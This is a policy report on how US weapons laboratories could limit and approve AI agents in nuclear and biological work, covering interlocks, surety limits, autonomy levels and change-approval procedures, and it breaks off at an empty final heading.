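# Safety interlocks for AI-accelerated nuclear, weapons and biological work in government laboratories

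## What the laboratories do and where AI has entered the work

A safety interlock is a device or rule that makes an action impossible until stated conditions are met, regardless of who or what requests it. American government laboratories rely on interlocks in nuclear weapons work, plutonium handling and research on dangerous pathogens, where a mistake could be terrible. Until recently, nearly all requests came from people, but now a request may come from an AI system that has searched a few thousand designs or picked the next experiment.

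### The laboratories and the agency above them

Three laboratories do most of the science behind the US nuclear arsenal. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Sandia split off from Los Alamos in 1949 to engineer the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 to spur new designs and provide some competition, according to the National Academies' *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (2015).

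Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the US Department of Energy, and they still divide the work as they used to. According to NNSA's *Locations* page, Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the safety and reliability of the "nuclear explosives package", the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia is responsible for specialised non-nuclear components and for the systems engineering of every US nuclear weapon.

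Companies run NNSA's laboratories day to day under contract. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia runs Sandia. A federal field office oversees each laboratory, with its own specialists in nuclear facility operations, cybersecurity and physical security. Approval by a laboratory is therefore different from approval by the government, an important distinction in this field.

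NNSA asked Congress for $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, 29% more than the year before, and $27.4 billion of that would go to warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The agency is running seven warhead modernisation programmes. Besides the three laboratories, it has four production sites and the Nevada test site. The three laboratories are among the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, many of which are devoted to open research in physics, energy, materials and biology. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, told Congress that it had a workforce of 40,000 scientists and engineers (*Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, 2025).

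### Four decisions that public debate runs together

"AI in nuclear weapons work" can refer to at least four decisions, and different people make them. An error in any of them could cause mass casualties, a nuclear or biological release, or the loss of weapons knowledge.

In the United States, only the President can order the use of a nuclear weapon. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of security policy, says in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026) that nobody in the military, the National Security Council or the acquisitions world wants an AI system to make the launch decision. He describes a range of AI uses, from checking the grammar of a policy memo to making that decision. The laboratories' AI work falls in between.

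The separation is not quite complete, because the government also wants AI to speed up nuclear forensics, the work of tracing a bomb or its debris to its source, partly to make the threat of retaliation credible. A President deciding whether to strike back could therefore be relying on an answer that AI helped produce. Lin's warning that many people treat AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth applies to this situation.

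**Designing and certifying a weapon.** Congress and NNSA decide which warheads to fund. The laboratories design them and then certify them, which means formally vouching that each weapon will work when ordered and will not go off otherwise. They rely on simulations, old test data and smaller experiments instead of full nuclear tests. Named experts make the judgement, and the laboratory directors have final responsibility for it.

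Operating a nuclear facility involves deciding whether a building that holds plutonium may run on a given day, and under what limits. The laboratory director manages operations under laboratory policies, which draw on federal law, Energy Department rules and input from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog. The local NNSA field office interprets those policies and oversees how the laboratory carries them out. This description comes from the National Academies and predates some of the current contractors.

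Authority over dangerous biological research is split among several bodies. An institution's own biosafety committee reviews the work, the funding agency attaches conditions, and federal regulators register laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* challenge list names six departments and the National Science Foundation as having a role in detecting and countering biological threats, but does not specify who approves a risky experiment.

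An AI tool can be harmless for one of these decisions and alarming for another. A program that suggests alloys has no bearing on a launch order, but an alloy it suggests could end up in a component that someone must certify.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is entering the laboratories' work mainly through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy leads the programme, the White House science office coordinates it, and Gil directs it. It aims to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade.

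In February 2026 the department published 26 "challenges", problems it wanted AI to help solve. Scientific American counted seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. The list grew to 33 in July, when other agencies joined. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the number that joined as 20, while the department's own document gives it as "over 15".

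Much of the weapons work in these lists depends on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as running a simulation or moving an instrument, as well as producing text. In the Department of Energy's July list, agents would translate a component's requirements into simulation set-ups, build the meshes on which the simulations run, design informative tests, and sort the results so that experts see the important ones first. Designers would watch and steer the work through coordinating software. The stated goal is to cut development time for weapon components and systems "from years to months". Another challenge on the list would have AI invent and test new ways of purifying plutonium and pass only the best to scientists, cutting the process from months to days.

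The wording on human control changed between the two lists. In February the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* called for an AI "facility operating system" that would schedule experiments at nuclear research facilities and steer them in real time, with approval gates and audit logs. The July text on experiments describes "execution support" and "human-supervised" tools, and it keeps weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgement. The documents don't make clear whether the agents may now do less or whether the same plan was drafted more carefully.

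Nearly all of this is still planned, but some AI tools are already in use. Surrogate models, which are fast approximations trained on the output of slow physics simulations, speed up the study of the stockpile, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that OpenAI had deployed one of its models inside the department's classified environments. Los Alamos has an AI-enabled supercomputer, Venado, and a National Security AI Office to coordinate its projects. In biology, the plans for Genesis include automated laboratories that gather data to fill gaps in the models. Gil's larger goal is to build "closed loops" in which computers choose an experiment, instruments carry it out, and the computers use the results to choose the next one.

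By Gil's account in November 2026, a year in, the programme was still some way from that. Around 15 agencies had joined, with more than $5 billion committed, and industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in resources such as computing and model access, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The consortium of outside partners had grown from about 40 in July to, by Gil's count, around 70. But he described the work as "limited by funding", and both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. Making old datasets usable by AI still required a huge effort, and the upgrading of scientific instruments was "not yet done". The instrument upgrades bear directly on safety because an AI agent can't operate an instrument that nobody has connected.

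It is harder to establish how far the weapons laboratories have got, because much of their use of AI is classified. Budgets, contracts and published plans are public. Claims that AI makes some task dramatically faster mostly come from officials, often without figures, and sometimes from documents written to win support. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, for example, is a one-page case for investment in the laboratory. The public record does not show how many agents run on classified machines, what equipment they can reach, or how often a safeguard has stopped one. Scientific American put questions to Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's headquarters and got no reply.

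### Interlocks, layers and three kinds of control

The door of an ordinary factory X-ray room has an interlock, a switch in the X-ray machine's power circuit. Opening the door breaks the circuit and stops the X-rays, no matter how senior the person opening it is or how urgent the job is.

It is also a physical control, a barrier or device that acts on matter and machines. The same room will have policy controls, which are rules and approvals, such as a requirement that an operator search the room and sign a log before switching on. It will also have cyber controls, which limit data, accounts and networks, such as a console that accepts only the logins of people with current training. A rule on a poster is not an interlock, because people can ignore it, but it becomes one if the console refuses to start until a second person has signed.

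A layer is one safeguard in a series, and it counts separately only if it can work when the others have failed. If the door switch controls both the cut-off and a warning lamp, the two count as one layer, because both fail if the switch sticks. An emergency stop button with its own wiring is a second layer.

Los Alamos has a much larger relative of that room, a facility where giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. Suppose an agent helps to plan the next shot there. (The arrangement that follows is invented for illustration; the real one is not public.)

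- *Policy:* an approved test plan fixes the range of settings and names the people who may authorise a shot. The agent can only propose.
- *Cyber:* the agent's account can read finished data and add proposals to a queue. It has no connection to the firing controls.
- *Physical:* the firing circuit stays dead until staff have cleared the area and turned a key.

Laboratories use all of these controls because each fails in a different way. A tired reviewer signs a proposal without reading it, an administrator gives the account too much access, or a switch contact wears out. The controls also protect different things. The key keeps people out of the blast area, but it does not stop a badly chosen experiment from going ahead once everyone is outside. Nothing like the door switch can protect a weapon design once someone has copied the file. Laboratories rely mostly on policy and cyber controls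 to protect certification and secrets, and those controls depend far more than physical interlocks on people paying attention.

### Safeguards sized for human pace

Human attention doesn't speed up with the rest of the work. If "months to days" in the plutonium challenge means from three months to three days, a team that used to bring reviewers four candidate processes a year could bring about 120. If one review takes two weeks, a single review board can finish 26 a year. The laboratory would have to accept a backlog that cancels most of the gain, add four more boards, or cut each review to about three days. The department's plan to show scientists only the best options would shorten the queue, but the AI system would then make the first cut, and somebody would have to check how it chooses.

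These numbers are illustrative, and good public measurements of the problem inside the laboratories are lacking. The closest is a count from the Genesis programme. Its first call for proposals drew about 5,000 submissions, while the department usually gets a few hundred, its chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). Coe read the figure as a sign of scientists' interest, and it does not show that AI wrote the proposals. It does show how quickly a review system can face more than ten times its normal load.

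Federal oversight is growing more slowly than the work it oversees. According to the Congressional Research Service, NNSA's 2027 budget request would raise spending on weapons activities by 35% and spending on federal staff by 10%, for a total of 1,992 people. Spending is a crude measure of workload, since much of the weapons money goes to construction, and Congress may not grant the request.

The department has noticed the mismatch, and in its February list it blamed the rules. It called the regulatory processes at high-hazard facilities "slow and fragmented" and the policies behind them "no longer compatible with the urgency of NNSA's modernization and production mission". It proposed using more AI, in the form of agents that would process the safety basis (the approved analysis of a facility's hazards and the controls it must have in place to be allowed to operate), automate safety analyses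 and cut planning and documentation time by over half. It also proposed tests of the AI's output, full audit logs and expert oversight. The July list has no challenge of that name, and it is unclear whether the work continued under another heading.

Some of that paperwork is surely slow for no good reason, and a program that finds the right clause in a thousand pages would help any reviewer. Automating the analysis itself is riskier. If one model plans the work and the same model, or a closely related one, writes the safety analysis, the analysis can miss the same hazards as the plan, so the two count as one layer under the definition above.

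## Turning "do no harm" into limits on what AI may do

A laboratory has to decide which jobs an AI tool may do before it works out how to control the tool. "Do no harm" is an obvious principle but an awkward one, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia look after weapons that would kill huge numbers of people if used. The phrase comes from medicine, and here it summarizes government rules rather than quoting them.

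For warheads, the central rules are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order dated August 2026. "Surety" means the safety, security and use control of nuclear weapons, and the order aims to prevent accidents and inadvertent or unauthorised use, not authorised use. A companion order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), lists "denial of authorized use" among the things to protect against, so by the department's standards a weapon also fails if it does nothing when the President orders its use.

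"Do no harm" could mean that an AI system must not cause unintended harm, must not assist misuse, or must not take an irreversible step unless a person is accountable for it. All three meanings are worth keeping, but none is enough on its own to settle every case.

### Three readings and their hard cases

If "do no harm" means "cause no unintended harm," it covers accidental detonations, plutonium leaks and injuries to workers. It allows an AI tool that makes a warhead more reliable, because the harm a warhead does is intended. Anyone who objects to the weapons themselves will find that unsatisfying, but this reading governs only how the work is done, and whether to have the weapons is for Congress and the President to decide.

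Limits on AI are hard to set because they can also cause harm, either by delaying action on what an AI system finds or by keeping AI out of a task. Suppose an AI system comparing old and new inspection data finds signs that a safety component is wearing out, but the laboratory's rules let nobody act on the finding until a six-month review ends. The review guards against a mistaken repair, but it also leaves the worn component in service for those six months.

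Delay can also protect people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists that the think tank held in February 2026. One panellist argued that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can calm a crisis, because talking through human channels leaves room for restraint. Whether delay is safe depends on what happens if nobody acts. Waiting in a crisis can help prevent a war, but a worn component remains a hazard until someone deals with it. The same is true of machines. An X-ray machine is safe when idle, but stopping a fan that keeps plutonium dust inside a building could let the dust escape.

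The rule that AI must not help misuse fits the surety order's demands for measures against theft, unauthorised access and malicious acts. It also has to cover knowledge, which nobody can take back once it is out. The rule is hardest to apply to testing. NNSA leads part of the government's work on whether advanced AI models pose nuclear or radiological risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it dangerous questions and know which answers are right. A flat ban on dangerous answers would prevent this testing, so the rule has to depend on who is asking, which machine they are using and where the answers go.

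Requiring an accountable person for every irreversible step matches how the U.S. Department of Energy approves work on nuclear explosives. The department requires two independent measures against every credible route to an accidental detonation. If both are in place, a designated official may approve the work. If the second is missing and the safety argument rests on something else, the decision goes to a more senior official, the under secretary for nuclear security.

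A fire sprinkler breaks this rule, since it soaks a room without anyone deciding at the time, and nobody would want it to wait. It is enough that a person approved the sprinkler in advance and answers for it, because it acts to make things safer and its worst mistake is probably a flooded room. (Even that needs checking in a building with fissile material, where water can create a hazard of its own.) Where a mistake could be a catastrophe, advance approval is not enough, and somebody has to decide at the time. People also approved the Soviet Union's Perimetr in advance. Austin Long of MIT describes it in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists meeting as a semi-automated command system that, once active and once certain conditions held, would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership.

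### How a principle becomes a number

None of these readings sets a limit on how much risk is too much. The U.S. Department of Energy concedes in the surety order that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. The same order's earlier edition, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), called that assurance "rarely achievable". For warheads, the department therefore uses limits on probability:

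- In normal conditions, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million for each credible accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

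The limits on premature detonation apply until the weapon receives the signals that enable it to work. The single-point limit, known as one-point safety, covers accidents that set off a warhead's conventional high explosive in one place. The design itself must meet this limit, without help from a separate safety device.

All three figures are in both the 2009 and 2026 editions. In the 2026 edition, they are NNSA's positions for negotiating with the military over the requirements for new or refurbished warheads, so they don't show what any warhead now in service achieves.

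The one-in-a-million limit applies once an accident has happened. If a weapon had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident during its life, its lifetime risk from such accidents would be 0.001 × 0.000001, or one in a billion.

Any such limit depends on how much risk society will accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes an earlier official report that based its limit on natural disasters. Expected yearly deaths from an accidental nuclear detonation should be no greater than the number of Americans who die in such disasters each year. To convert this into a limit per weapon, suppose disasters kill 500 people a year, a detonation would kill 500,000, and there are 5,000 weapons. The whole stockpile would be allowed one accidental detonation every 1,000 years, which is a chance of one in 5 million per weapon per year, or about one in 170,000 over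 a weapon's 30-year life.

With these invented inputs, the one-in-a-billion limit is about 6,000 times stricter. Few people would see one destroyed city as equal to a thousand years of storms and floods, but a plain count of expected deaths treats them as equal. Deciding what to compare with what is harder than the arithmetic, and engineering can't settle it.

For deliberate misuse, the surety order relies on qualitative requirements, with more detail in a classified attachment. A failure rate would mean little for such misuse because attackers don't strike at random.

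### Why an AI model has no such number

The warhead limits depend on a clearly defined event, and "greater than 4 pounds of TNT" leaves little room for argument about whether it has occurred. An AI model helping with the same warhead might misread a table, leave a hazard out of a summary or recommend a poor material, and the damage would depend on what people did with the output. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model's error rate on one task is therefore a weak guide to its error rate on another.

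Brute-force testing doesn't fill the gap. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take some 3 million flawless trials, all representative of the real work, and the count would start again when the vendor changed the model. Weapon engineers don't run millions of crash tests on warheads either, because they can reason from how particular materials and parts behave in heat or impact, but nobody has a comparably solid account of why a large neural network gives the answer it does.

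There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk to test against. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that technical experts should estimate a risk and that, in a democracy, public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Once a limit is set, engineers can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

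On this account, AI companies have merged the two jobs. They choose their own thresholds, test for general capabilities, and call the result a "safety case", a borrowed term. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard test for vehicles in general. They also point to safety integrity levels, a conventional scale of how often a safeguard may fail when someone or something requests or begins an unsafe action. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of such cases and the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. A general benchmark score can't substitute for such a failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of an AI arms race with China for the willingness to accept less, and they expect this to make military systems less safe and easier to attack.

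Their history somewhat oversimplifies the case of weapons. They credit broad democratic deliberation for the country's safety thresholds, but an older U.S. Department of Defense manual describes a narrower process for warheads, in which the Defense Department set the numerical criteria, issued them in documents specific to each weapon, and left the Energy Department to implement them. That was hardly a public debate, though officials who answer to elected leaders are still a better choice than a vendor to set these criteria.

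The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that a laboratory doesn't need to know how often a model fails if it can limit the effects of a failure. The numerical target then applies to the equipment around the model, such as a motor that cannot travel past a metal stop, and engineers know how to estimate failure rates for such equipment. This reply is consistent with Khlaaf and Myers West's view that safety belongs to a whole system in a particular use.

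The reply works for machines but not for advice, because no physical interlock catches the error if a model leaves a hazard out of an analysis and a tired expert signs it. On judgements such as certification, Khlaaf and Myers West have the stronger case. NNSA's own planners reached a compatible position earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) wrote that open problems such as bias and explainability call for caution in high-consequence decisions. Until researchers solve these problems, the strategy would restrict AI to validated solutions or to workflows with a person in the loop.

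### Sorting the work

Even without a number for the model, a laboratory can sort its tasks into four groups. The first group is closed to AI. In the second, AI may advise. In the third, it may act within an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which an automated system is allowed to act. In the fourth, it may act without approval for each step, although network controls still limit what it can reach. This working scheme draws on public proposals and is not official policy.

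One of those proposals comes from a researcher at the University of Greenwich and a British neutron source. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, sets out a scale for large facilities that many visiting scientists share:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; a person runs the experiment |
| 1 | Follows a fixed script, even if the sample is falling apart |
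| 2 | Adjusts itself to a simple signal, as in autofocus |
| 3 | Looks for particular features inside an operating domain, and returns control to a person outside it |
| 4 | Plans work across many samples, with a person able to veto |
| 5 | Forms and tests its own hypotheses without a person |

Le Houx considers level 5 an unacceptable risk at a shared national facility. He distinguishes passive agents, which only analyse data, from active agents, which can control hardware. An active agent would have to pass tests in a simulated copy of the instrument before it could send commands to the real one, and at level 4 it would need a full safety case.

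Speed is often the argument for letting an agent act at all. Le Houx gives the example of an instrument tracking a crack at a resolution of 100 nanometres while the crack grows by one micrometre a second. The crack crosses that distance in 100 milliseconds. He applies a safety factor of ten, so the system has 10 milliseconds to read the detector, interpret the data and move the equipment. No person can approve an action in that time. Many computer systems are also too slow, since sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard 10-gigabit link takes about 80 milliseconds. A system that misses the limit has to fall back to passive monitoring.

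Le Houx's scale measures how much a system decides, whereas the specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting grouped nuclear uses of AI by purpose. Their categories were research and development, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, force management, and force direction. They gave no numbered ranking, but thought research and development might carry less risk and decision support could carry extreme risk. Long's essay puts logistics and maintenance near the safe end and redesigning an attack in real time near the dangerous end.

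Both schemes are too lenient for a weapons laboratory if it applies them as written. Most of its work counts as research and development, and much of its AI is passive, a category Le Houx associates with minimal operational risk. But a passive analysis can influence a warhead that someone later certifies, and the Federation of American Scientists memo warns that even a model of warhead ageing could leak technical data if its security is poor. So a laboratory also has to ask how bad an uncaught error could be, whether anyone could undo it, whether stopping is safe, and whether something other than the AI can enforce the limits.

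### Six tasks and two close calls

Applying those questions to six laboratory tasks gives the groups below. Experiments on dangerous pathogens have their own rules and need to be sorted separately.

| Task | What AI may do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise published research | Act freely | Errors are cheap, and readers can check the originals |
| Steer an X-ray beam across a harmless sample | Act inside an operating domain | People are too slow, hardware can enforce the limits, and stopping is safe |
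| Search component designs in simulation | Act inside an operating domain | Bad candidates cost only computer time, but the results are sensitive |
| Screen finished parts for defects | Advise, with power to hold a part back | A missed defect could end up in a warhead |
| Find the cause of a defect in the stockpile | Advise | A wrong answer could leave the real hazard in place |
| Certify a warhead | Nothing; closed to AI | A named person must answer for the judgement |

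Closing certification to AI means that no AI system makes the final judgement or signs for it. The file can still include AI-generated evidence.

Whether to limit AI in design search is a close call, because there is a decent argument for letting it act freely. The agent touches no hardware, and every promising design still goes through detailed simulation, physical tests and certification. Ahrens and colleagues report that surrogate models can run up to a thousand times faster than the full simulations, with limited loss of accuracy. Requiring a person to approve each of several thousand candidates would erase that gain.

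An agent searching for the best-scoring design will drift towards any region where the surrogate overrates designs. Le Houx describes a similar problem in experiments, where an agent rewarded for finding surprises may chase detector glitches, and recommends that the agent check the instrument before trusting the data. For design search, the operating domain should be the range over which staff have compared the surrogate with the full simulation. Candidates outside that range should go back to the full simulation or to a designer. The search also has to stay on a closed network, because a leaked design is almost impossible to take back.

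Screening parts is closer still. Ahrens and colleagues point out that NNSA often needs small numbers of unique parts, and that the failure of any one can be catastrophic. They want real-time AI screening, much like the AI that helps doctors read scans, because manual inspection is slow. For example, a hypothetical tool might catch 95% of defects and wrongly flag 5% of good parts. If ten parts in each batch of 1,000 were defective, the tool on its own would pass an average of one defective part every two batches and hold back about 50 good parts per batch.

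Those two errors deserve different treatment. Holding a good part takes some of an inspector's time, so the tool can hold parts without a person's approval. A bad part that passes may sit inside a warhead for decades, so a person should still inspect whatever the tool accepts. This saves hardly any labour, which is a fair objection. In the worst case, slow inspection holds up the replacement of an unsafe component, which is again harm by delay. If factories make a part in large numbers, with enough real defects to test the tool on, the tool could become a validated solution in the sense of the NNSA strategy. It might then accept parts on its own within a stated range.

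Such a change should be made deliberately, but it can easily happen without anyone deciding on it. Inspectors who have watched a tool make good calls for two years may stop looking closely at the parts it passes. The tool would then be accepting parts in practice, even though its official role was still to advise. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes how excessive trust can turn a person who makes the final decision into one who merely observes. To prevent this sort of function creep, the Federation proposes "firebreaks" that would require new review, testing and authorisation before a support tool took on a riskier job. Firebreaks can work only if somebody keeps checking what job the tool is actually doing.

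## Writing the rules and assigning the approvals

Noticing that a tool's use has drifted into riskier work achieves little unless somebody has the authority to stop it. Nuclear facilities divide that authority across a series of approvals, so nobody can take a serious change from idea to operation alone. The last column of this table applies the task groups described above and is not an official rule.

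| Permission | Who holds it at a nuclear facility | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The contractor's scientists and engineers | Draft the change and its analysis |
| Review | The contractor's safety analysts and specialists, for example in fire or radiation | Find documents and earlier cases |
| Approve | The contractor's managers, or the government if the change goes beyond what it has already accepted | Nothing |
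| Operate | Trained operators | Act inside an approved operating domain |
| Stop | Operators, supervisors, any worker facing imminent danger, and the government | Stop equipment where stopping is safe |

Stopping work takes far less authority than starting it. Technicians can halt a job if they suspect a problem, but restarting it may need a signature from the federal field office. If equipment is safe when idle, a laboratory can therefore give an AI system broad authority to stop it but none to restart it.

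### Rules written for AI

The Department of Energy's AI policy is mostly a set of intentions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (October 2025) adopts a "graded approach", with more scrutiny for riskier uses. The department plans to classify uses as "high-impact" based on their importance to the mission and the possible consequences of failure. These uses are supposed to have human oversight, a way for people to intervene, and fail-safes.

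Three offices share the lead on AI governance at the Department of Energy, and an AI Governance Board coordinates the rest of the department. The department chose this arrangement over a single authority to draw on more expertise and win broader support. The drawback is that the strategy's governance chapter names nobody who can veto a particular tool. The department also promised a policy on generative AI for December 2025 and a precise definition of which AI research is exempt from federal requirements. The exemption matters a lot at a laboratory because staff could describe almost any work as research.

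Those federal requirements come from the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For such uses, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and ensure that a person can intervene. The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If AI drafts a hazard analysis and an engineer signs it, the laboratory can say that the decision rested on the engineer's judgement, though that is hard to believe if the engineer changed nothing.

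The memorandum exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks and systems integral to weapons. It could therefore apply to an AI maintenance-planning tool when it runs on an unclassified network at Livermore, but not when it runs on a classified one.

The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and it set minimum safeguards for other high-impact uses. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but the framework came from a different document. It is unclear how far agencies still treat it as binding, and classified work therefore depends mainly on the department's own rules.

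The Genesis Mission did not add a new approval system. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can't create new legal authority or funding. The order requires the department to follow existing rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains, and to vet outside users strictly. An experiment an AI system plans still needs whatever safety approval it would have needed before.

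### How a nuclear facility approves a change

Inside a plutonium building, the safety rule with the most force is much older than today's AI tools. Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers the department's nuclear facilities, and its safety basis requirements apply to those with enough radioactive material to pose a significant hazard. The department is revising its nuclear safety rules, so details may change, but the process has long worked like this:

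1. **Safety basis.** The contractor writes the hazard analysis and its controls, the government approves them, and the contractor must work within them.
2. **Screening.** Someone wants to alter equipment, change a procedure or run a new test. Staff check whether the approved analysis describes the thing they want to change, or leaves out the test they want to run. An identical replacement for a worn bolt normally goes no further.
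3. **The safety question.** Staff ask whether the change could make a known accident more likely or more severe, or create a kind of accident or equipment failure that the analysis doesn't cover. They also ask whether the analysis itself may be inadequate. A yes to any of these means there is an "unreviewed safety question".
4. **Approval.** If every answer is no, the contractor may go ahead on its own authority. If any answer is yes, it must get the department's approval first.
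5. **Later discoveries.** If somebody finds that the approved analysis may be wrong, the contractor must make the facility safe, tell the department and evaluate the problem before lifting any restrictions.

An unreviewed safety question means that a change may fall outside the hazards the government has agreed to accept, so the government has to look at it. Such changes aren't necessarily dangerous, and the government approves many of them.

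Connecting an AI agent to steer an experiment could trigger this process, because the connection may alter equipment that the safety basis describes. Each unusual test the agent designs could also trigger it, and evaluating these tests one by one would create the kind of backlog described earlier.

The better solution is to approve an operating domain in advance. Analysts can work out the worst accident possible for, say, a given maximum mass of material and maximum temperature. If the government accepts that analysis, the agent can vary the experiment within those limits, and an interlock can stop it from exceeding them. Nobody has to approve each run, but the people who set the limits have to be right about the worst case.

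### When the draft leaves out a hazard

Suppose a laboratory wants new radiation shielding on a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling plutonium. The new panels are plastic, lighter than the old ones and better at stopping neutrons. An engineer asks an AI tool to draft the change analysis. The draft covers radiation doses, the weight of the panels and their behaviour in an earthquake, and it concludes that the change raises no unreviewed safety question. It never mentions that the plastic burns. (The case is invented.)

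Screening should send the change forward because the approved analysis describes the glovebox and its shielding. Somebody should then catch the omission during the evaluation in step 3. The safety basis assumes a limit on combustible material in the room, and the panels would exceed it, so a fire could be worse than the one the government accepted. A fire specialist who compares the panels with that limit will answer yes, and the change will go to the field office.

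Suppose the specialist is busy and asks the same AI tool whether the draft has missed anything. When the tool wrote the draft, it searched the safety basis for "shielding" and "glovebox" and never retrieved the chapter on fire. It now runs much the same search and reports that the analysis is complete, so the specialist signs. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several layers at once.

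Worst of all, the error also removes the next layer of review. Because the answer on the form is no, the contractor can put the panels in the room without the government's approval, and the field office may see the change only as a line in a yearly summary. Wrongly answering yes would have delayed the work somewhat.

In a hypothetical case, the laboratory evaluates 500 changes a year and the tool omits a serious hazard from 2% of drafts, so ten drafts a year are defective. A specialist who works from the safety basis and misses 10% of the omissions lets one defective draft through, while a specialist who relies on the tool and misses 80% lets eight through, and the forms carry the same signatures in both cases.

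As a simple precaution, the specialist can list the hazards from the safety basis and a visit to the room before opening the draft. A second AI tool is a weaker check because it may miss the same hazards as the first. If the panels are installed, a worker who later notices the plastic can still trigger step 5, and fire suppression might limit the damage.

At Los Alamos that last layer is often missing. A June 2026 fire at the laboratory's plutonium facility was its fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) also reports that federal officials say most gloveboxes there lack required automatic fire suppression. Nothing suggests that AI had any part in those fires, but they show why a laboratory should check that safety hardware is installed before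 relying on it to compensate for a poor analysis.

### What AI drafts now

Actual use of AI seems most advanced in paperwork around nuclear safety. The Department of Energy describes a tool called PermitAI that searches and summarises 120,000 documents from 50 years of environmental reviews and helps analysts draft new ones. Other tools check projects for compliance. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, the department's main centre for reactor research, announced work with Microsoft on a tool to assemble the engineering and safety reports in nuclear licence applications. NNSA's chief information officer, Jamie Wolff, said in January 2026 that AI was already reducing routine paperwork and starting to support complex missions on secure networks.

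None of these accounts gives a measured error rate for safety analysis or a measured time saving. The February 2026 Genesis plan only set a target of cutting planning and documentation time by more than half. Engineers' drafts have omissions too, so without a count of omitted hazards, nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether AI drafts are better or worse.

Time savings also depend on which hours are counted. Suppose a change takes 200 hours of work, 60 of them spent on drafting. Halving the drafting time saves 30 hours, or 15% of the total. If reviewers need 30 extra hours to check the draft properly, the saving disappears. A fair trial would give the same set of changes to two teams, one with AI and one without, and count both the total hours and the hazards each team missed.

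The tool itself may also need approval. The department's quality assurance rules have long treated software for hazard analysis as safety software, which contractors must test and control. A calculation code for fire or radiation clearly qualifies. A general chatbot that writes the text around the calculation may not seem to, but the error in the shielding example was in that text. It would be sensible to apply the rules to any tool whose output goes into a safety analysis.

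### The case for fewer rules

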